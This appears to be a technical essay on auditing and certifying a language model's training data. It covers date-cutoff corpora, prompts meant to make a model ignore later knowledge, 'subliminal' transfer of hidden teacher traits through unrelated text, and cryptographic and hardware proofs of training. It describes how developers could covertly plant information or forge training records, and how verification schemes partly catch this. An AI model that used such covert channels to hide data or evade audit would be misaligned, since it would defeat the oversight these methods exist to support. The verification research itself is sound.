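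In a corpus of this size, those percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 12 million words. One sentence is enough to reveal who won a war, so a developer who reports that 99.9 per cent of the corpus is clean has told the auditor almost nothing about whether a particular fact is missing.

Catalogue dates also contain plain mistakes. Kocur checked 3,978 documents that came from outside the Polish digital libraries and found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern, in-copyright editions. The date field had flagged none of them. Searching for anachronisms catches many such documents, and Kocur's search reduced the number containing "Hitler" from 331 to zero. But it also produces false alarms:

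- The word "telefon" appears in 72,719 documents, legitimately, and "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914.
- A loan issued in 1908 ran until 1968, and a comic story from 1905 takes place in 1953.
- The scanning software had turned the year 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia.

Kocur therefore excluded documents on the basis of strong signs alone, such as "Gestapo" or a copyright notice, but excluded those with weaker signs only if they also used modern spelling. A late document with no telltale words would pass. Reading a sample of borderline cases by hand revealed one more document that should have been excluded, a pamphlet on negotiations in the spring of 1920.

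### Everything else that shapes the weights

The specification should cover the tokenizer as well as the list of texts. Before training, the tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually compute from a large sample of text. If that sample is modern, the vocabulary may contain "internet" as a single token, even for a model with a 1913 cutoff, whose training data should not include the word. Luo and colleagues avoided this by computing a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from their own corpus. However, they took the rules for the first rough split of the text from a modern OpenAI tool, so a full specification should include those rules too.

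Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription systems, which use language models to read scanned pages, are more accurate than older ones but sometimes insert modern facts into old text. Older software garbles the text instead. A model trained on its output achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. The team is now building its own transcription software for historical text.

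The hardest part is teaching the model to hold a conversation, because nearly all the examples are modern. Levine and colleagues started with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had talkie respond to newly generated prompts and trained it towards the answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

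Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training gave talkie some anachronistic habits, and the earlier version wrote in listicles afterward. The training could also pass on facts. A judge that only picks the better of two answers conveys at most one bit per choice, but 80,000 choices could convey as much as the 10-kilobyte program discussed earlier. The conversations are a bigger concern because they contain sentences written by a 2026 model. Levine and colleagues also released talkie's base model, which had none of this training, but a certificate for the base model would not cover the conversational one.

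Luo and colleagues were stricter about answers, accepting one only if all its words appeared in a particular source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Numbers also had to come from the passage. A program enforced the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Modern models were still involved. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, which human reviewers then checked, and a language model ranked the candidates. For a second set of 287,860 examples, TypewriterLM's own base model wrote the questions after fine-tuning on the first set, and a language model again did the filtering.

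The rule restricts vocabulary directly but meaning only indirectly. If a passage says that Prussia defeated Austria, the answer "Austria defeated Prussia" would also pass. The rule also doesn't help if the passage comes from a misdated volume. Even so, it leaves far less room for modern knowledge than free conversation with a modern model does.

The rule may not reduce performance much either. GPT-1900, another historical model, learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models wrote freely. A version of TypewriterLM fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples won 46.5 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with it. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so this result probably understates how much the rule reduces performance.

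### Dated models for finance

Economists have built models with much later cutoffs, mostly from web pages and news. The date of a web crawl rules out later text, but a library catalogue does not.

Post-training raises the same difficulty. He and colleagues made a model for each year from 1999 to 2024 and taught them to follow instructions with some 425,000 examples, of which GPT-3 had generated 67,136. A rule based on date, honestly applied, would exclude GPT-3's text from the 1999 model, so they used a rule about content instead. They had GPT-4.1 check each example for anything that appeared, or first became important, after 1999, and kept the example only if GPT-4.1 found nothing and reported the highest possible confidence. An auditor would have to accept GPT-4.1's judgement as part of the specification, and He and colleagues concede that GPT-4.1 can make mistakes.

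They tested the result by asking the models to complete a list of US presidents and sentences about six major events. No model gave a correct answer about anything after its cutoff. A dozen prompts could expose widespread leakage but would probably miss a single stray document.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger series, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of dated web text, and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. They conclude that removing later knowledge reduces performance very little, but their benchmark results are more mixed. The 2024 version averaged 58.1 per cent on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 69.2 for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary Google model of similar size. It came close on a test of completing everyday descriptions (72.2 against 76.0) but fell far behind on easy school science (54.4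 against 81.8). They attribute the gap mainly to scale. For their main purpose the loss does seem small, since portfolios based on the dated models did about as well as those based on a model trained on text from the whole period.

### Telling a model to forget

Building a dated model is expensive, so many researchers instead tell an ordinary model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. One prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes the instruction "you must assume you never learned it" for later information. The GPT-4o tests described earlier suggested that such instructions do little, and experiments from 2026 confirm this for newer models.

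Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some questions were settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest after every model's cutoff. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the performance gap between the two groups. If it had worked, the models would have done equally well on both.

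Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were simply harder by comparing two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, even though DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both. The result comes from a single pair of models, but it fits leakage better than difficulty.

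Reading the models' reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), yet when Li and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, 98.8 per cent of what they wrote didn't mention later events.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that either worked better before the question than after it. Even so, the average leakage rate was 22 per cent for GPT-5.4, 21 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because Ding and colleagues count every correct answer about a later event as a leak, including lucky or well-informed guesses. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 50 per cent when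 the cutoff was one day before the event and 7 per cent when it was thirty days before. This difference may be partly because some outcomes are easy to predict the day before.

Better prompts help models keep to a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a model a cutoff at or before the year of a war, battle or other event, then asked whether the event had ever happened. With a standard instruction, the model correctly answered "no" 72 per cent of the time. Having it first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised this to 90 per cent. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to recognise violations, which cut its leakage on questions from 77 per cent to under 1 per cent. But when it wrote encyclopedia-style text, 14 per cent of its claims still came from after the cutoff.

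Reducing the leakage of later knowledge may be good enough for an economist. But it can't support a certificate about the weights, because the instruction doesn't remove that knowledge from them, and anyone who writes their own prompt can leave the instruction out.

### A checklist for auditing a selection rule

1. Read the rule in the code that applied it. Find out which date field it used and what that field means for books, serials, reprints, translations and web pages.

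2. Get the complete list of selected items, with fingerprints, and the text both before and after cleaning. Ask for the list of rejected items too, with the reason for each.

3. Compare the dates with a second source, such as copyright status or the title page. Start with items that were exempt from the usual filters, since Kocur's late translations came from an exempt source.

4. Read a random sample, but don't expect too much from it. If 300 random documents contain no late ones, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are late. In Kocur's final corpus of 294,369 documents, that would still allow about 2,900.

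5. Search for words and dates that should not appear, after finding out how often they turn up in text that is certainly old enough. Read the borderline cases.

6. Search separately for the facts named in the certificate, including other spellings, formats and languages. State the length and tolerance that counted as a match, and check that the search tool can find strings that short.

7. List every other input to the weights: the tokenizer, transcription software, instruction data, and any model that wrote, filtered or judged examples. For each of those models, record which version the developer used and what is known about its training data.

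8. Trace any leaked answer to its source, then look for every document with the same fault. If TypewriterLM knows about 1918 because of one misdated serial, the auditor needs to check all the serials. If nobody can find the source, the certificate should say so.

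## Defining the corpus by a program or a model that generates it

Many errors in dated corpora came from misdated or mislabelled documents. A program that generates the whole corpus avoids this problem because it has no documents to collect. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) calls the output of an explicit algorithm, such as a sorting routine, procedural data and distinguishes it from synthetic data, which usually comes from a trained model. A certificate needs different evidence for each, because an auditor can read an algorithm but not a model's weights.

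### A generator small enough to check by hand

A cellular automaton is a good example because its rule is short. Suppose it has 12 cells in a row, with the last cell counted as next to the first. Under Rule 110, all the cells update at once. A cell that is on switches off only if both its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on only if its right-hand neighbour is on.

The program also needs a starting row, which it can get from a simple random-number routine. Begin with the seed, 7. Multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16, which gives 6. Repeating this gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and 3. Write 1 for each number that is 8 or more and 0 for each of the others. The program prints this starting row and then four updates:

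```
001110111100
011011100100
111110101100
100011111101
100110000111
```

Anyone can reproduce these lines by hand. A developer who chose among the 256 rules and 16 possible seeds to hide information in the data could pass on at most 12 bits, too few for the safe's six-digit combination, which takes about 20.

Formal grammars work similarly. One program that Jiang and colleagues used prints correctly nested brackets, such as "([{}])". It builds strings of 128 symbols, opening a new bracket with probability 0.49 and otherwise closing the most recent open one. When the number of open brackets equals the number of places left, it closes them all. Other programs print small exercises with their answers, such as "3 1 2 | 1 2 3" for sorting.

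### What an auditor needs to regenerate the corpus

One can easily forget to mention that the ends of the row join up. An auditor who assumed that everything beyond the ends was off would get the same first three lines but a different fourth line, 100011111100.

Larger generators have many more such details. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12-by-12 grid whose cells have ten possible states. A small neural network with random weights serves as the update rule. It takes each cell and its eight neighbours as input and gives probabilities for the cell's next state. The program draws the state from these probabilities, with a setting that makes the draw almost deterministic. Each sequence uses a new network, so generating 164 million tokens required about 80,000 networks. The program keeps only sequences that gzip, a common compression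 tool, cannot shrink to half their size. It then cuts each grid into two-by-two patches and gives each of the 10,000 possible patches its own token.

To regenerate a corpus like this exactly, an auditor would need:

- the source code, including the random-number routine, and the version of every library it uses
- all the seeds and settings, and the number and order of the sequences
- the filters and the tokenizer
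- any file that the program reads
- a fingerprint of the finished corpus, to compare with the regenerated one.

The fingerprint can reveal differences caused by the hardware, because processors don't all round numbers the same way and one different cell can change the rest of its sequence. The developer should therefore keep the original output as well as the program.

Sometimes the program and seed are not enough to reconstruct the corpus. In some of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the exercises started with two or four symbols and grew by two whenever the model reached 99 per cent accuracy. The corpus therefore depended on how quickly the model learned, so an auditor would need a log of each change or would have to repeat the training.

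A generator can also contain information from human text even if it never outputs that text. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) takes the rules of one grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure marked. The output consists of arbitrary symbols, but their arrangement reflects real English. A little information can also enter if the developer tries several generators and keeps the one whose model scores best on a test.

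### What models learn from brackets and automata

Training on such data can make other tasks much easier to learn. Jiang and colleagues gave very small models a lookup task, in which the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values and must then give the value for one marker. Models trained only on this task reached about 10 per cent accuracy. Models first trained on nested brackets reached 98 per cent, although the program that generates the brackets contains no lookup task. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols of the most helpful data, so it came from the order of the symbols.

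Some procedural data lowered performance. Models first trained to remove duplicates from lists scored 44.6 per cent on adding numbers written backwards, compared with 76.4 per cent for models without that training.

Jiang and colleagues then used procedural data as a warm-up before ordinary training. After a warm-up on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed only 55 per cent as much web text to predict such text as well as a model without the warm-up. That was still about 360 million tokens. The figure was 67 per cent for computer code and 86 per cent for mathematics, which needed a longer warm-up. A model with 124 million parameters also solved a few simple programming problems, while the same model without the warm-up solved none in up to 80 attempts. The largest models they tested had 1.3 billion parameters.

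Lee and colleagues worked with models of up to 3 billion parameters. After the 164 million automaton tokens, they trained on between 4 billion and 98 billion tokens of web text, mathematics or code, so ordinary data still made up at least 96 per cent of the total. The warm-up lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4 to 6 per cent in their main comparisons. Gains on reasoning tests were uneven:

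- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.
- On HumanEval, a programming test, there was no statistically significant gain.
- On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent.

They suggest that the automata teach a model to infer a hidden rule from examples in its context, since every sequence follows a different rule. The warmed-up models did contain 22 times as many components that match the current pattern to an earlier one as randomly initialised models.

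The automata also worked better as a warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Veitsman and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller model later trained on English, Dutch and Chinese, where a warm-up on English Wikipedia worked much better than any kind of non-language data. The best non-language data cut the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss by about 40 per cent, but scores on language tests barely changed. The two studies differ in model size, languages and training budget, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

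Models trained only on procedural data are far from generally useful. Their training data contains no words, and Jiang's and Lee's teams both discarded the part of the network that represents individual tokens before training on text. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pre-train entirely on synthetic data and then add a small, curated set of text, but they describe this as an open problem. For now, a developer who wants a useful language model has to add billions of tokens of ordinary text, and a certificate about that model will depend mostly on how well the developer specifies that text.

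### When a trained model writes the corpus

Language models are much more useful as generators because they can write training text in English, but that text can carry over information from their own corpora. Suppose a teacher model writes 500 children's stories to train a student model. An auditor can search the stories for the safe's combination. But if the combination is the owner's birthday and the teacher was trained on the owner's biography, the teacher might give a character that birthday without mentioning the owner or the safe. A complete specification must therefore cover the teacher's corpus and the corpora of any models that taught the teacher.

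The proof about random secrets still works if the password is also independent of the teacher's corpus and prompts, even if the teacher's text contains very subtle patterns.

The simplest way to meet this condition is to use a teacher whose corpus the certificate already covers. TypewriterLM's developers partly did this by having the base model write questions for its later fine-tuning. The condition is much harder to meet with a teacher available only through a company's online service. The developer can save everything the teacher wrote, but an auditor can neither regenerate the text nor inspect the teacher's training data.

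### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Searching a teacher's output may not reveal everything that a student can learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that never mention the trait. In a typical experiment:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
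3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the copy for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models in the original study chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did before training.

One explanation relies on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A theorem in the original study, summarised by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, shows that a small enough training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. In most of the experiments, the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, not from a change to its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a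 prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs when the meaning of the text is fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these paraphrases and, for comparison, another copy on paraphrases from a model given no favourite animal.

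The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher in the student whose teacher preferred dolphins than in the comparison model. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

The preference even passed through text that insulted the animal. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing", the student's preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points. Frequent mentions of the animals don't explain this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant increase.

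A language model had already scored how faithful each of these paraphrases was, and the researchers had discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. For the unrelated sentences, they had also removed any paraphrase containing words linked to the animal. A second model rejected only about 2 per cent of the paraphrases that had passed. Among the insults, the researchers found seven sentences about dolphins that had been softened or reversed, 0.3 per cent of those they checked. They found no telling differences in vocabulary. The word "wave", for example, appeared five times in the dolphin lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, always with good reason. No human reviewers systematically checked the paraphrases, so a subtle difference in meaning remains possible. But a developer running the same filters would have approved the data.

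Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the teacher directly, but a test for one expected trait could easily miss the effect. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a student often moves towards something similar to the teacher's preference. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred.

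Egan and colleagues propose a method for finding a trait that nobody has named. They have the teacher generate data for several different tasks, fine-tune the base model on each, and look for a change to the weights that is nearly the same every time. Exaggerating this change can reveal the trait, and the method recovered the animal preferences they had planted. But it always returns some direction of weight change, even when there is no trait, so they describe it as a screening procedure that does not certify what it finds.

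### Is it only an effect of the fine-tuning method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened above and below the best rank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

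The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instruction given before a conversation. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training. With no system prompt, it named them in only 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and unstable. They acknowledge that their most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

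In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the preference can transfer without LoRA, by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. LoRA is probably one of several settings that affect the strength of the effect. Because the effect is sensitive to prompts, an auditor who tests with the wrong system prompt could miss a trait that is there.

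Tang and colleagues also found that testing the teacher is not enough to predict what it will pass on. They gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it. Teachers trained with the statement at the start of each document showed about as strong a preference as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of it. The researchers conclude that we need to examine a teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

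### Teachers and students with different base models

Using a teacher from a different model family reduces the risk, but results differ on whether any risk remains. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, and vice versa, and saw no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect in a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that prefers cats. The Llama student named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while Qwen students did so in 57 to 80 per cent.

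In the most systematic comparison, Tang and colleagues counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student. With the same model as teacher and student, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and the median rise in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two Pythia models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, it happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a median rise of only 0.8 points. One of those runs still reached 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may overstate the effect in normal use.

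Transfer was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student writes a continuation of an ordinary document, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The preference for bears transferred from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A list of the training texts would contain nothing the teacher had written, so a specification also has to record any model that supplied probabilities.

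### Preferences, skills and facts

Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals, and even there it is not always clear what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the student of a teacher that prefers owls may have learned only the concept of owls, not the preference.

There is less evidence about skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a phrase, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. When they restricted LoRA to one part of the network, which they say is not standard practice, the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95.2. With LoRA on the whole network, the student reached 44.1 per cent. A student with a different base model did not improve.

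They also trained a teacher model to imitate a small random network that turns four numbers into four others. This mapping is closer to a contingent fact than to an ordinary skill, because reasoning alone could not reveal which random network the researchers had drawn. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher. A linear formula fitted to the real examples accounted for 27 per cent, so the student had picked up some of the network's more complex behaviour. A student that saw only the teacher's text learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

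*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) comes closer to testing individual facts. The researchers had teacher models memorise a fixed set of inputs and labels, then trained student models on the teachers' probabilities for only some of those inputs. The students learned something about the labels of the remaining inputs.

None of these experiments passed on a particular date or password through ordinary, unrelated text. A student trained on children's stories written by a teacher that knew a safe's combination might learn nothing about the combination, but nobody has shown that this is always so. A developer can avoid the question by choosing a teacher that never saw the combination.

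## Proving that the model was trained on that data and nothing else

Suppose an auditor has searched all 500 children's stories on a developer's list and found no trace of the safe's combination. The developer then hands over a file of weights. The list doesn't prove that the weights came from those stories alone, because the developer could have published the same list after training the model on the stories plus the safe owner's diary, or on much of the web. The third of the five conditions, that training matched the specification, therefore needs its own evidence.

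Proving that a model used certain data is much easier than proving that it used nothing else. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a model could not have reached its present state without exposure to an authorised dataset, such as a hospital's patient records. A developer can generate the proof in under a second because the proof skips the individual steps of training. It may be enough for a doctor who wants answers that draw on those records. But a model trained on the records and a thousand other sources has had the same exposure, so the proof can't show that any data was left out.

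To prove that the model was trained on nothing else, the developer has to account for every change to the weights between their random initial values and the released file. Even one unexplained change could have come from training on other data.

### Fixing the starting weights, the order and the seed

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient, the direction that reduces the model's mistakes on that batch, and moves the weights slightly that way. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals.

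An account of these steps is useless if the developer can freely choose the starting weights. A dishonest developer could train a model on anything, call the finished weights the "starting weights", and report no further training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe this trick and a subtler one, in which the developer picks starting weights that look random but are close to the weights it wants.

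The order of the data also matters, because each batch updates the weights that earlier batches left. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that someone who controls only the order can stop a model from learning, or even teach it behaviour that the data do not contain. So an auditor could read every document on a list and still be wrong about what the model learned.

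Choi and colleagues' remedy is to compute the seed from the data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

A public random-number routine then turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, the starting weights and the order. The developer can't tailor a document to the weights the model will have when it trains on that document, because those weights depend on the document.

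The developer chooses r, which allows several experiments on the same data but leaves a small gap. As with any seed a developer picks, the developer could search all 4.3 billion values and choose one that passes information to the model, up to 32 bits. That would raise the bound on the probability of guessing a 40-bit password to one in 256. An auditor could close the gap by drawing r at random after the developer has committed to the data by publishing a fingerprint of it, which prevents anyone from swapping the data later.

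### Running the training again

The most direct check is for the auditor to repeat the whole training run and compare the weights. This may be affordable for a small model, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did it routinely for large models would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Even an honest rerun may give different weights. One cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Software for graphics processors (GPUs) often sets the order using quick speed tests, and the order can vary from run to run.

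Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the effect of this on small networks. When they repeated single training steps of one image classifier, the resulting weights were about 10^-8 apart on the same GPU and about 10^-7 apart on a different model of GPU. Switching off the speed tests removed the difference on the same hardware but raised it to about 10^-6 between the two GPUs. An auditor with the developer's exact hardware and software can therefore demand a perfect match. An auditor without them has to allow some tolerance, and one who set it at 10^-8 would wrongly reject an honest developer who had used the other GPU.

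These small errors can grow over a long run, so auditors usually prefer to repeat short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint. This also takes less compute, but it leaves the other segments unchecked.

### Looking for traces of each batch

Choi and colleagues designed a check for those other segments that takes less compute. Under their scheme, Proof-of-Training-Data, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints. For a while after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document better than similar ones it hasn't seen. If the developer reports using certain documents between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, the model's predictions of them should improve sharply at the eighth. If the predictions don't improve, the developer may have skipped the documents or invented the checkpoint.

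They tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Testing 1 per cent of the documents in each segment was enough to distinguish honestly reported segments from ones where they had left out as little as 5 per cent of the data, and would take about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

The method is weak against documents that the developer hides, because the auditor can't test the model on them, and these are the documents a certificate most needs to rule out. The auditor can still detect large additions, because extra training moves the weights further than usual between two checkpoints. In one experiment, the researchers added 5 per cent more data to a single segment, all of it computer code, and the weights changed visibly more. But that addition was about 25 million tokens, and a note of the safe's combination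 might take twenty. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Its examples depend on what the model does during training, so nobody can fix them beforehand. For many current models, this would leave part of post-training unchecked.

### Signed records and secure hardware

Another approach is to record the training as it happens. The signed record proposed in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* also covers the training log, the main software libraries, the type of processor, and the start and end times, but the developer can still enter false information.

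*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) has the hardware sign the training record instead. Training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The system fingerprints everything that enters or leaves this area and signs the record with a key generated inside it. Each record contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so an auditor can trace a released model back to the raw data. The records go into a log that accepts additions but makes later changes detectable.

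In preliminary fine-tuning tests, the method in *Atlas* added less than 8 per cent to the cost of training. The auditor has to trust the hardware and whoever runs the log. *Atlas* does not try to defend against physical attacks on the machines, which is a serious gap if the auditor suspects the company that owns them. Spoczynski and colleagues also found limited support for verifying GPUs, which developers use for most large-scale training.

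Even a perfect hardware record shows only that a certain program ran on certain files. The auditor still has to read the program to make sure it doesn't contain or fetch other data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to the data and the weights, then produces a proof that the stated training procedure, applied to that data, gives those weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the data or the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can fold the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for a whole run.

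The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Kaizen as an attempt to make such proofs practical over many steps. Kaizen reportedly takes about 15 minutes to prove one step on a small network. The GPT-2 run described above had 18,000 steps, so proving it would take more than six months even if each step of the larger model took no longer. Some systems are much faster. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report that one takes less than a second per update for 10 million parameters, but they still consider this kind of method too slow for most purposes.

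Some cheaper proofs leave out the training data altogether, such as that of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which certifies a model's score on chosen test sequences.

A proof of training is also valid for any data the developer committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work in this field generally assumes the dataset is authentic, which excludes attacks where the developer forges it. If the data stay secret, the auditor can't search them either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a possible solution called ZkAudit. After proving the training, the developer runs a function chosen by the auditor, such as a search of the data for the safe's combination, and proves that the result is correct.

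### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's method, published in September 2026, records every training step but repeats only a random sample. This makes it much faster than a full proof. It works as follows:

1. The developer declares the program that carries out one training step. The system turns it into a self-contained file, measures its size and fingerprints it. The size matters because a program with secret texts inside it could teach them to the model, whatever was in the declared batches.

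2. At each step, the system records fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after the update. It does the same for the optimiser state, the running figures that help determine later updates. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, and the system signs it with a key that it uses only once, so nobody can quietly alter the record later.

3. Once the system has recorded a step, a random draw decides whether to repeat it. If so, the system runs the declared program on the same inputs and compares the results with the record. The developer can't tell in advance which steps it will repeat.

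4. When the developer releases the model, the auditor computes its fingerprint and checks that it appears in the record.

5. The record also contains a hash of every sequence of L consecutive tokens in the training data. To find out whether the developer used a passage, the auditor hashes it and looks for a match. If there is none, and the record accounts for every step, the developer did not train on that passage.

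For speed, the system fingerprints the weights with what Liu and Sharma call a sketch. It multiplies each table of weights by a much narrower table of random numbers and hashes the result. If this reduces a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers, for example, anyone who wants to change the row without changing those 10 numbers must alter at least 11 of its weights.

The fifth step answers the auditor's question directly, but only for exact sequences of at least L tokens. Like the 50-character search tool described earlier, it could miss the safe's combination, so an auditor who has the data should also search it.

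On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent while repeating 1 per cent of the steps. At that rate, it detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty whenever the amount reached the level that earlier research found could poison a model. It therefore catches some additions that Choi and colleagues' checks would miss.

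All of this depends on a program that runs on the developer's own machines and holds the secret keys. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to stop the developer from copying, changing or imitating it, and they describe its security as an engineering assumption. Their formal proofs allow for a stronger foundation, a virtual machine that proves its own computations, but they gave this up for speed. They didn't carry out a full professional security audit, though they did ask an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record that would pass as valid, and it failed after eight hours. That is mildly encouraging, but a company with a lot to hide could try for much longer.

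The method also guarantees nothing about the starting weights except that the auditor sees them. For a certificate, they should come from a seed fixed in the way described earlier.

### What random replay can catch

Suppose the system repeats each step with a probability of 1 per cent, and repeating an undeclared step always exposes it. The system then misses all k undeclared steps with probability 0.99^k, so it detects at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^k. The table also gives the chance of detection if the system repeats 10 per cent of the steps.

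| Undeclared steps | Chance of detection, 1% repeated | Chance of detection, 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 500 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

Random replay is therefore good at catching a developer who secretly trains on a large amount of text over many steps, but poor at catching one who adds a single undeclared batch. A 95 per cent chance of catching one undeclared step would require repeating 95 per cent of all steps, which is nearly the same as training the model twice.

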